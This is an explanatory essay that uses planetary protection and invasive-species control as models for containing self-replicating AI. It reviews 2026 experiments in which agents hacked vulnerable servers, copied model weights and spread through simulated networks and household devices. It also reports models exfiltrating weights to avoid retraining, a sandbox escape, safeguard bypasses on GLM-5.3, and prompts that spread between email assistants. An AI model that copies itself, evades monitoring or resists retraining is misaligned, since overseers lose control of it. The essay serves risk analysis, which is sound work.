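# Planetary protection and invasive-species control as models for containing self-replicating AI

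## Why compare self-copying AI with microbes on spacecraft and pests on islands?

Planetary protection, practiced by space agencies, means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and any life from other worlds off Earth. Biosecurity, handled mostly by border, farming and conservation services, means keeping harmful species and diseases out of places where they do not belong and removing or limiting those that get in. Both deal with things that multiply, so a single survivor can undo years of effort. AI systems that copy themselves to new machines would pose a similar problem. Planetary protection and biosecurity have decades of written rules, tests and failures to learn from, so they are candidate models for containing such systems, though programs differ from organisms in ways that limit how far the lessons apply.

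### Planetary protection and biosecurity

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, maintains the planetary protection rules that spacefaring nations refer to. NASA set up a Planetary Quarantine Office in 1963, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 committed states to avoid harmful contamination of both other worlds and Earth. COSPAR's policy guides compliance with the treaty but is not legally binding.

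The current version of COSPAR's planetary protection policy (COSPAR, 2026) has two objectives. The first concerns forward contamination, which means carrying Earth life to another world. If bacteria from a launch site grew on Mars, a later mission might find them and mistake them for Martian life. COSPAR explains that the policy protects the scientific study of how life began and evolved, not other worlds for their own sake. The second objective concerns back contamination, which means bringing possible extraterrestrial life to Earth, where it could harm people and ecosystems. COSPAR ranks this second objective as the highest priority for Mars exploration.

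Missions fall into five categories. Categories I to IV cover outbound missions, with stricter rules for targets that matter more to the study of life and are more likely to be contaminated. Category V covers missions that return to Earth. Mars sample missions fall into the stricter of its two subcategories, restricted Earth return, which requires scientists to treat samples as possibly alive and hazardous.

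Biosecurity has a much wider scope. *One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health* (Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to cover the exclusion, eradication and management of plant pests, animal diseases, invasive species and some genetically modified organisms. Before the border, officials scan for emerging threats and list prohibited species. At the border, inspectors examine what arrives and may quarantine it. Behind the border, other teams search for anything that got through and try to remove it, or at least stop it spreading. Unlike COSPAR's policy, much of this rests on binding international agreements, including a World Trade Organization agreement on plant and animal health and a convention on ships' ballast water. Hulme and colleagues describe the continuing difficulty as balancing prevention with trade and travel.

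People in both fields distinguish containment from eradication. Containment means keeping something inside a boundary, whether or not anyone destroys it. Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area.

### How a replicator differs from a chemical spill

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can also copy themselves. Bacteria and rats are replicators, but spilled oil and many weapons are not. Montague points out in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that an agent that cannot spread by itself, such as anthrax spores, reaches only as far as its delivery system carries it. A self-spreading agent can travel far beyond where it was released.

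Removing most of a contaminant achieves less if what remains can reproduce. Suppose a clean-up crew misses one bacterium, and its descendants double in number every day. After 10 days there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them, and after 20 days there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. If a second crew then kills 99.9% of them, about 1,050 survive. That is roughly the population on day 10, so the second clean-up delays the growth by only ten days, and by day 30 there are again more than a million. If a crew removed 99.9% of a 1,000-litre oil spill, one litre would remain, and ten days later there would still be no more than one litre.

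No population doubles for ever, since food or space runs out. Many never get going at all. The reproduction number, usually written $R$, captures which way things will go: it is the average number of new copies that each existing one produces, counted over its whole lifetime. Starting from $N_0$ individuals, the expected number after $n$ generations is

$$N_n = N_0 R^n.$$

In ten generations, a thousand individuals grow to about 2,590 if $R = 1.1$, whereas if $R = 0.9$ they fall to about 350 and keep declining. A control measure can therefore eliminate a population gradually by holding $R$ below 1, provided that nobody relaxes it while a few individuals are still alive.

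Brener and Cockell (2025), in *Rethinking planetary protection*, reach the same threshold from ecology. They treat planets as islands and ask whether arriving microbes would reproduce faster than they die. If the birth rate is $\mu$ and the death rate $\lambda$, each microbe leaves on average $\mu/\lambda$ offspring, which is another form of the reproduction number. If this ratio is above 1, the population can persist indefinitely, and if it is below 1, the population declines to extinction, though perhaps slowly. They conclude that planetary protection should focus less on the probability of growth and more on whether a given environment permits it, which they consider a yes-or-no question.

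That is slightly too simple for small numbers, as they partly concede. In the simplest model of random births and deaths, a single arrival's line dies out by chance with probability $1/R$, even when $R$ is above 1. With $R = 2$, one arrival fails half the time, while ten independent arrivals all fail only once in 1,024 tries. Ecologists therefore pay close attention to propagule pressure, which is how many individuals arrive and how often. They call a population established once it sustains itself without new arrivals.

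COSPAR's latest revision is based on the same idea. For the icy moons and dwarf planets of the outer solar system, the trigger for concern is now temperature rather than the presence of water, because no known Earth organism can replicate below −28°C. A microbe frozen in colder ice may survive for a long time, but it won't multiply.

### Weights, agents and three kinds of AI replicator

The AI models behind today's chatbots are files of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Many companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. A customer's program sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. Other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

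A model by itself only produces output. An AI agent combines a model with ordinary software that acts on this output, for instance by running a command or renting a server. The software then returns the result to the model, which outputs the next step.

An AI replicator is an AI system that copies or spreads itself to new machines or other agents without a person directing each step. These systems vary considerably in what they copy and in what the copy needs to work.

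Some AI replicators would copy their own weights to each new machine. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay posted in March 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, puts the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at about one terabyte, or two bytes per parameter. Uploading them over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. Upload time is proportional to size, so an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters would need about three hours. The copy also needs a machine powerful enough to run it. Once it has one, no AI company can cut it off by closing an account.

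Other self-copying agents would leave the weights where they are and run on rented or stolen access to somebody else's model. The essay's example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in about 50 kilobytes of text, which holds each agent's instructions and personality; the rest is free to download. In the essay's harmless illustration, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her credentials to rent a server, installs the framework there, copies its text files across and starts the second agent. None of these steps is hard for current models. The scenario is more worrying if the user has stopped monitoring the agent, or if the agent pays its own bills.

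This sort of replicator has more points of failure. The hosting company can shut down the server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and banks can block its payments. But the agent can switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model that no provider controls. According to the essay, this threat will probably arrive sooner than a model escaping with its own weights, but it is much less dangerous, because a model capable of that escape might also be able to do far worse.

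A prompt-borne replicator is smaller still: a text instruction that makes AI agents pass it on to other agents, with no weights copied. Imagine an email telling any agent that reads it to forward the message to everyone in its owner's address book. Each agent stays on its own machine and only the text moves. (When people do the forwarding, as with a chain letter or a chatbot persona that users post online, the definition of an AI replicator does not apply.)

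Biology offers a rough guide to the differences, though the comparison is an inference. A model that travels with its weights resembles a bacterium, which carries its own machinery for reproducing. An agent on borrowed access, or a forwarded prompt, is more like a virus, which must use its host's machinery. The microbes that COSPAR counts on spacecraft and the rats that conservationists hunt on islands are self-contained in the same way as bacteria, so the lessons from controlling them probably fit weight-carrying replicators best. Against the other two kinds, defenders can also protect or withdraw the host.

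### Who has drawn the comparison

Biologists linked planetary protection and invasive-species control before anyone added AI to the comparison. Invasion science studies organisms that arrive outside the range in which they evolved, and in *Planetary Biosecurity* (2021), Ricciardi, Cassey and colleagues proposed applying it to spaceflight. They had reason to doubt that existing precautions were enough. They noted that researchers had isolated bacteria with extreme resistance to radiation, drying and disinfectants from the clean rooms where NASA assembles spacecraft (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Warn of “Alien” Invasions and the Need for Planetary Biosecurity*, 2021). They argued that existing protocols for detecting invasive species early, assessing the hazard and responding fast could also be used against extraterrestrial contaminants. Early detection is especially important because invasions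 are hard to forecast, and isolated places such as islands and lakes are the most vulnerable.

The case holds even if contamination is unlikely. Universe Today's *We're constantly battling invasive species here on Earth* quotes the group's comparison with major earthquakes and nuclear meltdowns, which are rare but harmful enough to justify special safeguards. Cassey added, in a University of Adelaide article, that preventing contamination on Earth costs far less than preventing it on Mars.

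Ricciardi, in a release from McGill University, proposed combining DNA sequencing with careful databases of clean-room organisms. If a mission found life on Mars, scientists could then check whether it had arrived on one of the two dozen or more spacecraft that went there earlier. By fairly direct analogy, a registry of known AI models and agents would help an investigator who finds an unfamiliar agent on a server work out where it came from.

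In 2021 the group complained that invasion biologists had no part in COSPAR's planning. COSPAR's current list of panel members includes planetary scientists, microbiologists, engineers and a space lawyer, but lists no one under invasion biology.

The comparison with AI is newer. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning systems that reproduce with inherited variation and so undergo natural selection. They mainly compare these systems with bacteria and pests that become resistant to antibiotics and pesticides because imperfect control favours whatever escapes it (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). The phrase "invasive species" comes from the TechRadar headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

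The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the alarm is premature. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI so far resembles livestock more than feral animals, because people set the tests and decide which versions survive. He considers computer viruses the closest analogue for AI that did go feral, and says they have caused no true catastrophe in decades. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting.

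Much of this dispute is about evolution, but containment poses a simpler problem, since a replicator that never changes still doubles in number. Boudry himself finds it plausible that AI will someday reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and thinks it would then probably be very hard to eradicate.

AI containment lacks a measurable standard, as Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They propose that agents should not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised, that every variant should carry a signature its developer can revoke, and that developers should keep records of each system's lineage. These rules are sensible, but none sets a numerical limit. COSPAR's general guideline, by contrast, limits the probability of contaminating a protected world during the period reserved for biological exploration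 to no more than 1 in 1,000.

A search found no published work that turns planetary protection standards into standards for AI. The following sections do so, and label it as inference wherever it occurs. They describe how strict the standard is for each practice, how anyone checks that a spacecraft, laboratory or island meets it, and how often the practice still fails.

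## Can AI systems already spread on their own?

In laboratories, AI systems can already copy themselves from one computer to another if someone tells them to and the computers are easy to break into. Two research groups showed this in 2026 on servers and a simulated office network, and a third came close on simulated household devices. All three set up the target machines to be vulnerable, so their experiments are better evidence of what AI systems can do inside a weak network than of whether a population of copies could establish itself on the internet.

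A year earlier there was much less evidence that AI systems could replicate on their own. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues released in 2025, separately tested parts of replication such as obtaining computing power or copying out a model's weights. Five leading models of the time managed many of these parts but posed no credible threat of replicating.

### Copying from server to server

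Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a single prompt telling it to break into a named server, find login details there and install a complete copy of a model, together with the software that lets the model act. The agent worked without help, and a run succeeded if the copy then answered queries.

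The servers were easy to break into. Each ran a small web application that the researchers had built to contain one simple security flaw, and none had the firewalls or intrusion alarms that a company would normally use. Each application also stored the server's login details where the flaw exposed them, which real web applications rarely do.

The results for the first server were as follows, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

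| Model | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen model | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen model | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen model | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen model | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen model | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen model | 12 of 36 | 33% |
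| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run on their makers' computers and cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them copy the largest Qwen model instead. Their scores indicate what open-weight models may do once they catch up. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but every copy it made was a Qwen model that succeeded in 19% of its own runs.

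Claude's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and GPT's from zero to 33% in seven. Claude improved because it got better at ordinary system administration, not hacking. Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 of its runs but produced only six working copies. Opus 4.6, released three months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29. It had become better at moving a very large set of files, installing the right software and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. A safety test that measured only hacking would have missed this improvement.

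GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops from 33% to 15% and the largest Qwen model's from 19% to 7%. But the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and describing the task as a security exercise could stop them from refusing. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

To test whether copies could make further copies, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and planted a different security flaw in each of the last three. After one prompt on the first machine, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to the second. The copy there attacked the third machine, and the copy on the third attacked the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. This meets the full definition of a replicator because working copies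 made further working copies.

A rough reproduction number follows from such figures, although extending them beyond the laboratory is an inference. If a copy makes $k$ attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it leaves on average

$$R = kp$$

new copies. With the largest Qwen model, $p$ was 19% on the first server, 9% on a second and 6% on a third. Even at 6%, $R$ passes 1 at the seventeenth attempt. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt per hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days, which gives an $R$ of about 14.

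This calculation's weak point is that real networks would not offer 240 such servers. Each target must have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models, and about 119 gigabytes of free space for the largest Qwen model. It must also have a flaw that the agent can exploit. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. The researchers told the agent where each target was, and they think finding targets would be the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory.

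Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours, which works out to one doubling every 53 minutes. The researchers present this as an upper limit.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

Worms are programs that spread between computers by themselves. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, as other worms have, so fixing the flaws it exploited was enough to stop it. In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that instead works out a separate attack for each machine, using an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

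Researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, office computers and smart devices. On average, it gained administrator control of 23 machines and started copies of itself on 20, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty code that the model had written. The worm still spread because new copies kept attacking machines that earlier copies had failed to take over, and copies shared any passwords they found. This resembles the effect of propagule pressure in ecology.

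Repairing known flaws would give less protection against this worm than against WannaCry. The team added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. Given published security notices, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. When WannaCry struck, many organisations had not installed a repair that had been available for months. Organisations that slow would not keep up with an attacker that needs only days. The Toronto worm also sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls, though nobody had told it to improve itself.

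The network favoured the attacker even more than these figures show. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran antivirus or monitoring software. Purpose-built tools handled most of the installation work, which the model kept getting wrong without them. In the main runs, the worm did not copy any weights, because the team had too few GPUs and all the copies used a shared pool. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

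Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its own model on any captured machine with a GPU. Copies on weaker machines don't carry the model's weights and instead send their questions to a machine that has a GPU. Only five of the 33 machines were GPU hosts. A defender who cleared those five and blocked outside connections should be able to stop the other copies from planning attacks, but this is an inference because the experiment included no active defence.

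### Small models on household devices

The shortage of suitable servers would matter much less if a replicator could run on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this possibility for Anthropic, which released their results on 12 October as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

Researchers split an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a second model running on unfamiliar machines, and it succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware.

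The researchers then released a worm among eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that only one of the open-weight models they tried completed every step. That model, GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. A line of copies can therefore get better at spreading without any change to its weights, which is a simple form of the inherited variation that Müller, Szathmáry and Steels warn about.

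GLM-5.2 did not copy itself to the devices, however. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the simulated devices were too small for it, so it directed the copying from a separate server. It installed a model with 8 billion parameters on each device. The copies depended on a central machine that a defender could have switched off, whereas the worry about household devices is that no such machine would exist. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call their success rate an upper bound.

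Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that their instructions told them to spread and that the targets were open. He is right that this falls short of self-replication, and Zhou and Freeman agree. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton also tried a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the TV boxes has. Although the model had a list of the three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

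The forecast matters more than the demonstration. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Replicators that carry small models might follow soon after, with a doubling time of days. If they doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infected device would become a million in two months.

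Such a population would have little computing power. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's calculation for Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them TV boxes and cheap routers. Working in groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 data-centre GPUs. The population would be hard to remove, because unplugging any one box would achieve almost nothing.

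Later evidence bears on the forecast indirectly. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (29 October 2026). Irregular had recorded no stronger result from an openly available model. GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's flagship, whereas the forecast concerns models small enough for household devices. But open-weight models are getting better at breaking in, a step that Anthropic's open devices made unnecessary.

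### Prompts that spread between agents

A replicator carried in a prompt doesn't need to break into a machine. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by Cohen and colleagues, in which a malicious prompt spread among AI email assistants. The assistants retrieved the stored message containing the prompt while handling other mail and sent it on. In September 2026, OpenAI found planted instructions of this kind reproducing themselves in a simulation.

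Text of this kind would probably spread faster than weights and attract less notice. A prompt fits into a single message, while Palisade's agents needed half an hour or more to set up each copy of a model.

### Whether AI systems try to spread

These experiments tested whether AI systems can spread when instructed to (capability), not whether they try to spread without instructions (propensity). In earlier tests of 32 systems, 11 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, as Air and colleagues note, even though measured capability there rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

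Researchers have provoked AI models to try to copy themselves under special conditions. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, gave models access to a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

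Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may lack any lasting motive to replicate. They expect this to change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent with a distant goal does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. Their experiment does not test this prediction.

An agent can also escape without replicating. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software. It did not transfer its weights or copy itself, according to Air and colleagues. The biological analogue is a single organism that escapes but does not establish a population.

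AI companies' safety policies have become less strict about autonomous replication. Anthropic and OpenAI both used to list it among the capabilities that called for safeguards. Anthropic has since removed it from the relevant thresholds, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

### Would defenders notice?

Many security experts doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes one who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues concede that their targets were easy, but answer that AI systems are getting better at hacking anyway, and that the new element in their work is the copying that follows a break-in. The Toronto experiment partly answers the objection, since its machines had flaws that real attackers use, but nobody was defending them either.

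Other experts argue in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that transferring files as large as model weights would look suspicious to anyone monitoring the network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Their agents also used several transfer methods and gave each copy different settings, so defenders have no fixed pattern to search for. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, though nobody had suggested it.

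The reply is fairly strong for the machines that matter most. A replicator with large weights needs servers with powerful GPUs, where a 100-gigabyte download is least surprising. Size is an even weaker safeguard against small models. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, an 8-billion-parameter model is about 4 gigabytes, roughly as much as a household downloads when it streams a film. But a company that closely monitors its network should have a good chance of catching the scanning and break-ins that come before any transfer.

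The experts in Live Science worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about AI getting out of control. That priority is sensible, but replication is still a concern, because a criminal can tell an AI system to copy itself even though the system has no motive to do so. In Palisade's tests, one prompt was enough to start the copying. Once the copies run by themselves, defenders face the same problem regardless of who started them.

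### What AI-built worms might cost

Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much damage computer worms could do if AI helped people build them. Their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is titled *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* and does not cover AI that spreads by itself. They put the cost of two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They think either could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to its code.

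The main obstacle to such worms is obtaining an "elite exploit", meaning attack code that spreads without any action by users, gains extensive control and works against widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms had used them by the end of June.

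Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The default assumption was that the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards. Under these conditions, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such attacks that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

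AI may be closer to the supposed level than the respondents thought. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They judged that AI had not yet reached the level, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. However, they could not rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would reach it.

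In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models now existed. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. It is uncertain whether GLM-5.3 would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit.

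The median survey respondent expected that giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos gave defenders about five months, during which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the affected machines still need to be patched, and the makers of cheap devices like the TV boxes seldom send out security updates.

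## How clean must a spacecraft be before it leaves Earth?

A lander bound for Mars may carry up to 500,000 bacterial spores, which are dormant cells that can survive heat, drying and radiation. If it will search for living organisms, the limit for its surfaces falls to 30. These limits came out of decades of argument, and they rest on the chance that an Earth microbe would grow after it arrived, which scientists still cannot estimate well.

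### What each mission must do

The requirements depend on where a spacecraft is going and whether it will land there. In its 2026 policy, COSPAR sorts missions as follows.

| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any outbound mission to a place that matters little to the study of life, such as Mercury or Jupiter's moon Io | Basic documents and control over where the launch rocket ends up |
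| II | Missions to places of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, such as Venus, the Moon and comets | A short protection plan and reports; for some lunar landers, a list of organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | Clean-room assembly, limits on accidental impact and sometimes a limit on microbes |
| IV | Landers on Mars and, by default, on icy worlds | Clean-room assembly, microbe counts and, where necessary, partial sterilisation |
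| V | Missions that return to Earth | For restricted return, containment of samples and hardware, which the next section covers |

An ordinary Mars lander may carry at most 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. It may carry at most 500,000 in total, including spores between joined parts and inside materials such as paint and glue. The surface limit is only 30 spores for missions that look for living organisms or enter "special regions", where Earth microbes could probably multiply or Martian life might exist. A team that cannot sterilise the whole lander can often sterilise only the parts that touch the samples or the special region, if it then keeps them clean.

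A Mars orbiter does not have to meet the spore limits if its team shows that the chance of hitting the planet is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the following 30.

The 2026 version of the policy has new rules for icy worlds, which are bodies with a mostly icy outer layer that are massive enough to be nearly round. Earlier versions singled out Europa and Enceladus, moons of Jupiter and Saturn, but the 2026 version places every icy world in Category III or IV unless the mission team can justify Category II. That requires showing that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. A team that can't show this must instead show that the chance of delivering a living organism to such a place is below the same limit.

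The team behind Europe's JUICE probe met the limit without counting microbes. The probe will fly past Europa twice on its way to Ganymede, another of Jupiter's moons. According to *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026), the team avoided lengthy analysis by relying entirely on a low probability of hitting Europa. JUICE will eventually crash into Ganymede, but COSPAR cites a calculation that material would need at least 7,000 years to sink to a warm enough depth.

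### Calculating the chance of contamination

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Sidney Coleman worked out the basic calculation in the mid-1960s. In simplified form, it multiplies four numbers:

$$P_c = N \times S \times H \times G.$$

Here $N$ is the number of organisms at launch, $S$ the share that survive the trip, $H$ the chance that a survivor reaches a habitable place, and $G$ the chance that it grows there. Suppose a spacecraft carries 10,000 organisms, 1% survive, one survivor in 1,000 reaches a habitable place, and one in 10,000 of those grows. Then

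$$P_c = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.0001 = 0.00001.$$

That is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of a 1 in 10,000 limit. Strictly, the product is the expected number of organisms that grow, but when it is this small it almost equals the probability that at least one grows.

Engineers can measure or model most of the factors, but growth is the exception. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a chapter of a 2006 report to NASA, found little scientific basis for any estimate of it. Estimates for Mars published between 1964 and 1978 differed by a factor of up to ten billion.

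| Chance of growth | Chance of contamination with 10,000 organisms | Most organisms allowed at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion |

So the same limit could require near-perfect sterilisation or almost no cleaning, depending on a number that nobody knows.

The formula also treats each organism's chance of growing as independent, whereas Brener and Cockell regard a site as suitable either for all the organisms that reach it or for none. Suppose 100 microbes reach a site that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being suitable. The formula gives a risk of 1 in 100. On Brener and Cockell's view, the risk cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, and removing half the microbes would hardly change it.

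Scientists still use the calculation despite these problems. Brener and Cockell cite an estimate of 2.25 in 100,000 for NASA's Europa Clipper, though that figure is very precise for something so uncertain. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) uses the same formula as a starting point for assessing microbes that astronauts might deliberately take to Mars to make supplies there.

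### From a shared risk budget to a spore count

COSPAR adopted its first numerical standard at a meeting in Florence in 1964. The chance of a single living organism aboard a lander had to be below 1 in 10,000, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3-in-100,000 chance of hitting the planet. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), the study group based its figure on informed guesses. Each member present gave a best estimate for every factor, and they discussed the results until they settled on a value.

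Sagan and Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance of finishing a long programme of biological experiments before anyone contaminated Mars. They imagined 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. In 1969, COSPAR accordingly set a total risk of 1 in 1,000 for the whole period of biological exploration and gave each spacefaring nation a share. If 60 landers had split that budget equally, each could have used about 1.7 in 100,000. (A later section considers whether a budget of this kind could work for AI.)

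NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975, had to fit within the American share. Technicians first cleaned each lander until it had no more than about 300,000 spores on its surface. Then they baked it in dry heat, which reduced the number by a factor of 10,000, to about 30. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* put the resulting risk at 6 in a million per lander.

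Viking's measurements suggested that Mars was much less hospitable to life than Sagan had feared. In 1978, a committee of the US National Research Council estimated the chance that Earth microbes would grow there at less than 1 in 10 billion on most of the surface, 1 in 100 million below it and 1 in 10 million at the polar caps. These values caused further dispute, and the National Academies later acknowledged that the committee had chosen them subjectively. In 1984, COSPAR made mission categories the centre of its policy in place of the probability calculation.

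The spore limits came a decade later. In 1992, the National Research Council advised that ordinary landers should be as clean as the Viking landers were before baking, and life-detection missions as clean as Viking was afterwards, and COSPAR agreed. The limits of 300,000 and 30 spores are therefore based on what engineers achieved in the 1970s. Teams can count spores, so these limits are much easier to apply than a probability of growth, which teams cannot measure. But the National Academies note that a fixed count still implies some value for that probability. The limits therefore still include a guess about growth, though mission teams no longer have to defend it.

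### How technicians count spores, and what they miss

To check a spacecraft, technicians swab sample areas and transfer what they collect into a liquid. They heat the liquid to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most active cells but not heat-resistant spores. Then they put it on a nutrient gel at 32°C for 72 hours and count the colonies that appear. They use the counts from the sampled areas to estimate the total for the whole spacecraft.

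Teams don't measure all the numbers that go into the result. Swabs cannot reach microbes inside paint or glue, so teams use standard values per volume of material. In 2006, those values still came from data collected before Viking. Teams also calculate whether a spacecraft meets the limit of 30, by counting spores before the final heating and dividing by the known killing power of the treatment.

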